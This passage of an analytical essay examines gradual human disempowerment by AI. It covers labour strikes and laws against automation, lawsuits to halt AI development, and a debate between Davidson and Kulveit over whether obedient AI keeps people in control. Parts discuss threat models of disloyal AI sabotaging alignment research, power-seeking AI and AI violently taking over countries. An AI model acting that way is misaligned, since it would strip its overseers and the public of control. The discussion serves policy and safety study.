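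Since March 2026 many American insurers have had to publish their denial rates and the share of appeals that succeed, but they don't have to disclose how often their own reviewers override the software. They can also combine all services into one number. UnitedHealth denied 17% of ordinary Medicare Advantage requests in 2025, the highest rate among the six large insurers KFF compared, but the published figure doesn't show which kinds of care it refused. The company released an audit of its medical policies in November. According to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), the audit covered how the company writes its criteria but not how it applies them.

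An override rate alone can mislead. In the example, reviewers who spend five seconds on each denial override 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Careful reviewers would have the same rate if the software made only five mistakes per 1,000 denials and they caught them all. A regulator could check which is happening by adding denials it knows to be wrong to the queue, as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. It could also have one or two independent doctors review 50 random denials a day, spending ten minutes on each. After a month, they would have a good estimate of how many wrong denials were reaching patients.

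## Dockworkers, screenwriters and other organised resistance

Dockworkers and screenwriters have used strikes to limit automation. They had leverage because their employers could not operate without them, whereas an insurer can keep operating while patients appeal its denials. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that bans fully automated port equipment until September 2030. Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on how studios use AI. People with less leverage have turned to legislators, town councils and courts, with mixed results so far.

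### The dock contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) negotiates for 24,000 container workers at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas (FreightWaves, *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*). Their strike won a promise of large pay rises but did not settle the dispute over automation (Labor Notes, *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). Talks broke down in November 2024 because employers wanted more semi-automated equipment (Angell, 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). The two sides reached a deal shortly before a second strike deadline in January. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it (Schuler, 2025, *Done Deal*).

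The *Master Contract* between the union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the cranes that lift containers on and off ships. Employers may add more of the cranes that stack containers in the yard and have people operate them remotely. But each new yard crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, the two sides negotiate the number of operators locally.

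The union cannot veto other new technology. An employer must notify the union and then has 120 days to agree on staffing with the local branch. If they don't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the hearing. An employer can therefore get a binding decision in about seven months plus the length of the hearing.

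A terminal must pay $10,000 a day if an outside auditor finds that it has broken these rules. That is roughly what 23 experienced dockworkers earn in an eight-hour day at the current rate, so a terminal that eliminated more than 23 such jobs could pay the fine and still save money. Dockworkers may also stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, which is the stronger penalty.

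The union's 2018 contract already banned full automation, according to FreightWaves' *ILA*. The new contract kept the ban and let employers expand semi-automation in return for staffing guarantees.

Experienced workers' basic pay will rise from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029, which gives employers more reason to automate. Suppose a terminal employs 60 yard-crane operators and could manage with 12 if each supervised several cranes. At 2,080 hours a year per worker, cutting the other 48 jobs would save about $3.9 million a year in wages at $39 an hour and $6.3 million at $63. The union's president, Harold Daggett, has told members they need to compete with the machines. He warned that people who accept shifts and don't turn up could compromise the union's aim to outperform automation, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.

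West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, had already accepted more automation. S&P Global (2023) reported an ILA video's claim that automation had eliminated about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. In their 2023 negotiations, the West Coast workers secured a guaranteed number of mechanics at automated terminals and a share of a $70 million bonus for working through the pandemic. They had less success in offsetting their earlier concessions on automation, according to S&P Global.

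The ILA has also made employers pay for technology it could not keep out. When shipping containers replaced loose cargo, dockworkers lost the work of packing and unpacking it. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that other people pack, and the union later won two more royalties at the same rate. A container with 10 tons of cargo now provides $20 for extra pay and $10 for health care. These payments have lasted for decades, but the union has had to keep them in each new contract. It could do so because its members could still close the ports.

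### The screenwriters' contracts

The screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), mostly sought to stop studios from using AI to reduce writers' pay and credit, and did not ask for a ban on the technology. Without a rule against it, a studio could have a model produce a poor first draft, hire a writer to fix it, and pay and credit her only for revising existing material. The table draws on the guild's summaries of its 2023 contract and the contract that replaced it in May 2026.

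| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated text | Does not count as a writer's work or as source material | Unchanged |
| Writers' own use of AI | Allowed if the company consents, but the company cannot require it | Unchanged |
| AI material given to a writer | The company must disclose it | Unchanged |
| Training AI on scripts | The guild may argue that this is prohibited | The company must also tell the guild if it licenses scripts for training, and the guild can ask to discuss payment |
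| Writers on a series | At least three to six, depending on the number of episodes | Mostly unchanged |
| Rise in most minimum pay rates | 5%, then 4%, then 3.5% | 1.5%, then 3% in each of three years |

The AI rules protect writers whom a studio has hired, but they do not require it to hire anyone. The staffing rule does more to protect jobs by requiring, for example, at least five writers for a ten-episode series. It does not apply if one writer is hired to write every episode. Few people can do that alone on a normal schedule, but a writer who chose to use AI might manage it, and the studio could then employ one person instead of five without breaking the contract.

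A writer who would otherwise have worked at the minimum rate throughout the strike lost 21 weeks' pay. Even if she then worked every week until May 2026, the pay rises in the 2023 contract would have returned only about 13 weeks' pay, and the studios would probably have offered some of that without a strike. The strike was worth it for her only if she also gained from other terms, such as higher payments for streaming, or from keeping the AI rules in later contracts.

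Fortune (2026) reported that the 2026 negotiations took only weeks and involved no strike. The guild's main concern was its health fund. Costs had risen by 13% a year since 2019, while a shrinking industry employed fewer writers to pay into it. The new contract should bring in at least $321 million more over four years, though members will also pay higher premiums and deductibles. About 90% of voters approved the contract, according to WGA (2026).

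The new clause on AI training gives writers very little control. A studio has to tell the guild about a licence and discuss it if asked, but does not have to pay writers or accept a refusal. The clause might not apply if a studio trained a model on its own scripts without licensing them to anyone.

The actors' union won a restriction on AI performers the same year. Producers may use an AI performer only if it adds "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects this to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases. The restriction's effect will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret the phrase, particularly if a producer argues that a large saving counts as value.

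### How automation weakens a strike

A strike relies on implicit control, so it weakens as the employer comes to need the strikers less. Suppose an employer loses *L* for each day that it is completely closed, the strikers can hold out for *T* days, and machines or replacements can keep a fraction *f* of the business running. If meeting the union's demand would cost *C*, the employer saves money by giving in when

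$$(1-f)\,L\,T > C$$

Suppose a terminal loses $2 million for each day it is closed, its workers can strike for 50 days, and their demand would cost $30 million. If nothing moves without them, a full strike would cost the employer $100 million, so it should settle. If the terminal can keep half its business running, the strike would cost $50 million, and the employer should still settle. At 80%, the strike would cost $20 million, and the employer can wait it out. In this example, the union loses its leverage once the terminal can do more than 70% of its business without the strikers, well before their jobs have disappeared.

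A few workers can keep a great deal of power, though, if everything else depends on them. If 20 people operate the only cranes that can unload a ship, they can close a terminal where software does all the other work. The ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes may therefore be worth more to the ILA than the jobs it protects. If operators could work from an office in another state, the employer could more easily bring in substitutes during a strike. But the operators' power to close a terminal also gives its owner a stronger reason to replace them.

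Strikers also have more leverage when a stoppage does damage quickly. Ships start queuing on the first day of a port strike, while studios can release finished films and shoot scripts they already have. This is probably one reason the writers had to strike for so much longer than the dockworkers. The writers' position improved once the actors went on strike in July 2023, because a studio with a script still needs a cast. Workers whom software could replace can gain leverage when workers it can't replace strike at the same time, so the limits on AI performers help to protect writers too.

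Writers and other people who produce text or code are likely to lose this leverage early, because once software can do their work well enough, an employer can copy it. Dockworkers are less secure than their recent victory suggests. Machines that could do much of their work already operate in Los Angeles, so the contract, more than any technical obstacle, keeps those machines out of eastern ports. Nurses and electricians should keep their leverage for longer because they do physical work in widely varying places. The technicians who maintain data centres may keep it longest, but there are few of them, and they could use it to raise their own pay without helping anyone else.

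### Laws for workers who are easier to replace

Delivery riders and taxi drivers who get work through an app have much less leverage than dockworkers, since a platform can usually replace them within minutes. The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to protect them. It covers more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*. Fisher Phillips explains that if a platform appears to direct and control someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review.

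EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. It is too soon to know how many met the deadline, but some started late. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had at one point taken no steps, and Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about how countries would apply the rules. Delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law. If a country is two years late, a driver whose account an algorithm closes during that time may have no claim under the directive.

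California's unions won a law on automated management on their second attempt. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. In September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, which focuses on discipline and dismissal.

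SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or a personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must also tell the worker that it used AI, describe the data involved and name a person who can explain the decision.

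Requiring other evidence is better than requiring a signature, because a reviewer who looks only at the software's output has not complied. The requirement would not have protected the employee whom Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, recommended firing, since records of 17 late arrivals would easily have corroborated the decision. It should help someone whom a system wrongly marks as unproductive, if the reviewer's other evidence comes from outside that system. The law is too new to have produced any results.

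Newsom signed several other bills that unions had sought. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists a ban on using AI to predict workers' emotions and a requirement that licensed health workers remain the decision-makers in clinical settings. Another law prevents California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and public schools must employ human staff.

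Those last measures could do more for implicit control than SB 947. If the law bars a university from replacing its lecturers with software, the university still needs them even when the software can teach, so they can still use a strike as leverage. Most of the private sector has no such protection, and a private college that replaced its lecturers could charge lower fees. California's legislators would then face pressure to let the public university replace its lecturers too.

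### Data centres

Residents who oppose a data centre cannot withhold labour, as strikers do, but they have leverage because the company needs land, electricity, often water, and usually permission from officials they elect. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US data centres that opponents had blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. The nearly unanimous ballot results of November 2026 suggest that opposition has since spread.

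A local refusal often changes a project without ending it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data centre. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. If ten towns would suit a company and nine refuse, it can still build in the tenth, although the delay and extra expense may be considerable.

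Many opponents of data centres are worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and some would presumably accept a quiet one that paid for its own power. Their opposition can slow AI development whatever their motives. They have the most leverage before construction, because a completed data centre needs few local workers and a town that has come to rely on its property taxes has a reason to keep it.

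### Suing to stop development

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint cites warnings from the companies' own executives and cases in which AI agents hacked companies and government websites.

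The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. To sue under the competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge to halt a whole industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet will be much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

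States have filed similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company did not attribute the pause to Florida, and it could resume whenever it judged the safeguards sufficient. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, asking for a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

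Plaintiffs do not need to be economically useful to sue. Four small organisations can take the largest AI companies to court, and a judge who agreed with them could order those companies to stop. A government would still have to be willing to enforce the order, which is less certain if officials believe their country's wealth or security depends on the companies.

### Do gradual scenarios leave out conflict?

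Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues have largely ignored this kind of opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that their scenario contains feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, while the public watches it happen. He considers this implausible because rapid technological change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. Highly skilled workers may now be better placed to organise than the people earlier machines displaced.

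Jedlička expects society to split. People whose income depends on AI would defend it, and those who had lost work or autonomy would form a movement against it. Countries would also diverge, since the EU, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently. He uses "social singularity" for the point when people react strongly enough to the expected arrival of very advanced AI to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming people early enough to act.

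Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance loses its force once institutions no longer need the people who resist. Jedlička's historical examples give this some support. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced troops and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. Mill owners could carry on with machines and cheaper workers. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. If the unrest came late enough, a government might already have automated the security forces it would use against a revolt.

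Recent cases support Jedlička's account of the present. Dockworkers kept a ban on machines that ports elsewhere already use, and unions in California won a law within a year of a veto. Kulveit and colleagues describe competitive pressures in detail but give no comparable account of how people organise against them, so their scenario probably makes the early stages look smoother than they will be.

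These cases don't show what happens once workers are no longer needed, because every group that won a strike was still needed when it won. The West Coast dockworkers are the closest to a test case, and they struggled to regain what they had given up even though they could still close their ports. The writers' gains on AI in 2026 were modest, which also fits the reply, but rising health costs explain this at least as well.

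The outcome may depend on whether people use their leverage, while they have it, to win protections that will last after it is gone. Union contracts are poorly suited to this because they expire, and the union then needs enough power to win the same terms again. A law stays in force until legislators repeal it, so opponents of automation have an advantage if they can pass one early. The writers' contract ends in May 2030 and the dockworkers' that September. By then the machines will presumably be better, and each dockworker replaced will save an employer $63 an hour. If the ILA keeps its ban under those conditions, that will be stronger evidence for Jedlička's view than anything unions have won so far.

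## Would AI that obeys its owners prevent disempowerment?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, argues that AI that does what its owners want might give people other ways to keep their influence once employers no longer need workers and strikes stop working. He makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks convincing versions of their argument depend either on AI that does not do what its owners want or on a few people taking power from the rest. Kulveit and others replied below the post and disagreed with Davidson more about institutions than about technology.

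### Davidson's objection

Davidson accepts that human work could lose its value, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest their money and warn them when they were about to lose control. The owners would also have most of the money to spend, so they would decide which films, news and ideas succeeded.

He agrees that most people could still lose out, since only a minority owns much capital and governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need. He counts this as concentration of power. He guesses that a future in which obedient AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The distinction may not matter to citizens who have lost their influence, but it affects which remedies would work. Competition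 law and safeguards against coups could help if some people remain in charge, but would do much less if nobody does.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit assumes that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks disempowerment could still happen, but agrees that the argument would fail if AI instead carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks even the first, weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger.

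He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. These would either be loyal enough to solve it or disloyal enough to sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. David Krueger, another of the paper's six authors, expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI. If so, companies would not use a solution to alignment even if researchers found one, because competitors would overtake them. Davidson's optimism therefore requires loyal AI to perform nearly as well as AI that simply makes money.

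### Whom a government's AI would obey

Kulveit's main reply is that AI in an institution will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. His example is the British Crown. The tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no influence over tax collection. If AI ran a ministry, the minister could end up in a similar position.

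Government AI could instead obey a particular person, such as the US president. Kulveit points out that this would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight it. His dilemma is a problem for anyone who says government AI will be "aligned" without saying to whom.

Davidson asks why ministers would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Ministers might see the problem and still not act. Stopping the Robodebt scheme would have left a gap in the Australian budget, so even a truthful AI adviser might not have persuaded a minister to do it. A state also has many official aims, and somebody has to decide which matters most when they conflict.

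A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, opponents overthrew James II, the American colonies won independence by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. The commenter thinks that in the equivalent scenario, AI would violently take over some countries and the others would then surrender, which is closer to a conventional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

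This is a good objection to using the Crown as an example of how rulers gradually lose power. It is less damaging to Kulveit's claim about where the process can end, because British officials now ignore the king's personal wishes without rebelling against him. But the people who took power from kings wanted it for themselves, and obedient AI would not. Kulveit therefore has to assume that an institution's budgets, rules and rivals can constrain its leaders even when nobody inside it is trying to. That is plausible for a junior minister but less so for a president who can replace the software.

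### Whether people would choose honest advisers

Ideas also weakened kings. The same commenter noted that the best writers were mostly commoners, and that aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe that the people should have more power. The French court read Voltaire partly because none of its flatterers was as witty. AI could similarly persuade people to hand over power if it produced the most engaging books and videos. But the commenter suspects that wit will not be scarce, because even if groups that want people to stay in charge funded only 1% of the AI producing such material, they could probably make theirs about as engaging as everyone else's.

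Kulveit thinks Davidson relies too heavily on people's power as customers. Economists usually take what customers want as given, but people learn what to want from their culture. Kulveit claims that poor people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous online accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replies that people will own the AI that produces culture, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. But another reply pointed out that owning the AI may not help much if the owners are shareholders in companies that compete for attention. Those companies would earn money from whatever people kept watching.

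Owners could replace loyal AI advisers with ones that flatter them. A business owner may cancel an adviser that says her plan will fail and subscribe to one that praises it. Making the best case he could against his own view, Davidson imagined companies dropping truthful AI because it made them look bad and customers preferred flattery. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available.

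Davidson still expects AI to be truthful where people can check its answers, and thinks this honesty might carry over to other questions. His hope for loyal advisers largely depends on this. The business owner can check her tax return within a year, but by the time she could check a forecast that her grandchildren will have no say over their government, it would be too late to act on it.

Even a perfectly honest AI adviser gives people information but not the power to act on it. It could tell a dockworker years in advance that his employer will stop needing him, but he would still need a vote, savings or allies to respond.

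### Living on investments

Kulveit sees several problems with relying on income from capital. When technology changes quickly, it is hard to buy a fund that includes whatever will become valuable. Property is also secure only while the state protects it, though people in Britain and the United States tend to take that security for granted. Some of the proposals for public funds would tax AI and share the proceeds, which also depends on the state.

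Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that someone who loses her savings today can still work. Suppose one woman earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in savings, while another has no job and lives on $50,000 a year from $1.25 million invested at 4%. If the government seizes their savings, the first woman loses the equivalent of two years' pay but still has her salary, while the second loses her entire income.

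The commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). But only its early investors gained from the years of growth before the listing, and people still need money to buy shares.

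Investing later than others can greatly reduce the public's share of an economy's capital. Suppose the public and a group of insiders each own half of the capital and reinvest everything they earn. The insiders get into the best companies first, so their funds grow by 20% a year, while the public's grow by 10%. After 20 years the public is almost seven times as rich, but it owns only 15% of the capital.

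Another commenter replied that the rules on who can invest restrict AI at least as much as people, so they would concentrate wealth among some humans without moving any of it to AI. The reply supports Davidson's view that the danger is concentration of power, but not his hope that most people could keep their influence by investing.

AI could itself become rich only if it could save money. Davidson doubts that it could, because anyone can make more copies of an AI system, and competition between the copies would push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. A critic answered that companies also compete, yet some make a profit, reinvest it and build lasting advantages. An AI-run company could do the same. If the law allowed it to have no human owner, as Bayern's scheme might, nobody would be entitled to its profits. Davidson wants a person to own any such company unless there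 is strong evidence that its AI is deeply aligned.

He also suggests that the state give everyone some money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing a new government payment every year. This works if the government still protects people's accounts once it no longer needs their work, which Kulveit doubts.

### Richer with less power

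People might also gain from trading with AI that is better than they are at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. Each meal the AI cooks means five fewer reports for its owner. If the owner instead gives the person three reports for each meal she cooks, she gets six reports for an hour's work, rather than the one she could have written herself. The owner gives up six reports for two meals instead of ten. Both are better off, although the AI's owner produces far more and probably has far more political influence.

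A cook can refuse any trade that would make her worse off, but this protects her from absolute disempowerment only while she can afford a kitchen, ingredients and somewhere to live. If AI companies outbid her for the land and energy these require, she can no longer cook, however good the terms of trade. The argument therefore assumes that people keep enough land and energy, or enough income from other sources to pay for them.

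A related dispute is whether AI continues an old trend. For generations, people have depended on companies and governments that no individual understands or controls, and they have mostly become richer and healthier. On this view, AI is one more institution that people cannot personally supervise. A participant in the discussion replied that governments have needed their citizens, which is why even terrible ones have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of them. Davidson finds a version of this point persuasive. Cultures that made their people unproductive used to lose out to others, and he agrees that AI could remove this constraint.

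Krueger says that gradual disempowerment is already happening, citing the race between AI companies. If so, some of the trend is old, and the general improvement in people's lives counts as evidence against him. The stronger case for alarm is that a future break from the past could end this improvement. Such a break would require AI to do nearly all the work that institutions need from people, because even a few workers who are hard to replace, like the crane operators at a port, can keep a good deal of power.

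### Whether a few leaders could coordinate

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control of AI that obeyed them. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have excellent advice. If competition threatened them all, they could agree to limit it.

Krueger sees several ways this could fail. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders did so, others might have to follow to stay competitive. Leaders might also fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating. Suppose two companies would gain 100 between them by slowing down. The leading company demands 70 because it is giving up its lead, and the other demands 50. Their demands total 120, so both keep racing, although either would have been better off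 with 30 than with nothing.

Davidson himself added another obstacle. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another's to verify that it would keep an agreement. The second country would refuse, because it could not be sure that the inspecting AI wouldn't pass on its secrets. Davidson expects leaders to cooperate, but this depends on there being few of them and on their being able to check what the others are doing. He thinks power will probably become concentrated enough to make this easier, though that concentration would be a concern for everyone else.

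### The public argument in late 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies began arguing in public about how much control to give AI. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it could do so safely. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Davidson similarly wrote that withholding control from aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

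Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that there would also be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball calls the expectation that people will give up control a "silent consensus" in his essay of that name (Ball, 2026). He told Axios that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

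Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. He distinguished governing, which he does not want AI to do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reported that he accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because, he said, they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

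The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear in an office. Estimating how long a patient will need care and sorting contracts are both tasks, yet both can affect who gets public money. Amodei's position depends on a society being able to automate most of its tasks while people keep control of its government. Kulveit and colleagues think that automating enough tasks changes who governs.

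On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes their two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes, who writes about educational technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. He has a point, since the limits can rise. But requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards first could still delay a release.

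Altman and Brockman do not think that obedient AI would be enough. Even with perfect alignment, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They worry about how intelligent the AI is, whereas Kulveit worries about the institutions that use it. A limit on intelligence would not stop a ministry from giving all its decisions to AI that was only slightly better than its staff. Altman had come closer to Kulveit's concern in July 2025, when he expressed a fear that people would come to rely on AI they could not understand, and that "without a drop of malevolence from anyone, society can just veer off" (The Washington Times, 2025).

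OpenAI and Anthropic have not shown that they can coordinate. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic can take these steps alone, so they do not show whether rivals can agree on a limit and check that the others keep to it. Both chief executives say they want to slow down, so they could start by agreeing to do so.

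### Whether there is time to respond

Davidson thinks that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait. A coup or an AI takeover might be impossible to stop once it became visible, but a slow process would give people time to understand the problem, and better AI to help them solve it. This assumes that people will learn what is going wrong before they lose the power to change it, but a government may no longer be able to do without its AI by the time the harm is obvious.

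One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) took almost the opposite view. The expert said that all the leverage for avoiding the worst outcomes might lie in the next five years, because after that people might depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to turn them off. The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasoning and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries.

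One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It also mentions that people may feel disempowered or lose mental abilities. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts on average gave this risk a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

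The experts were more worried about power becoming concentrated. They estimated an 18% chance that it would cause a catastrophe without new precautions and 11% with them, and 23.5% chose it as one of their top three concerns. That ranking fits Davidson's view, but the two risks overlap. One expert imagined people delegating decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would be an example of both.

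The estimates are a poor guide to how likely gradual disempowerment is. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that it is easier to picture a security threat causing a catastrophe than slow social change doing so. A loss of influence that took 30 years could be well under way in 2030 without having killed anyone or cost $100 billion.
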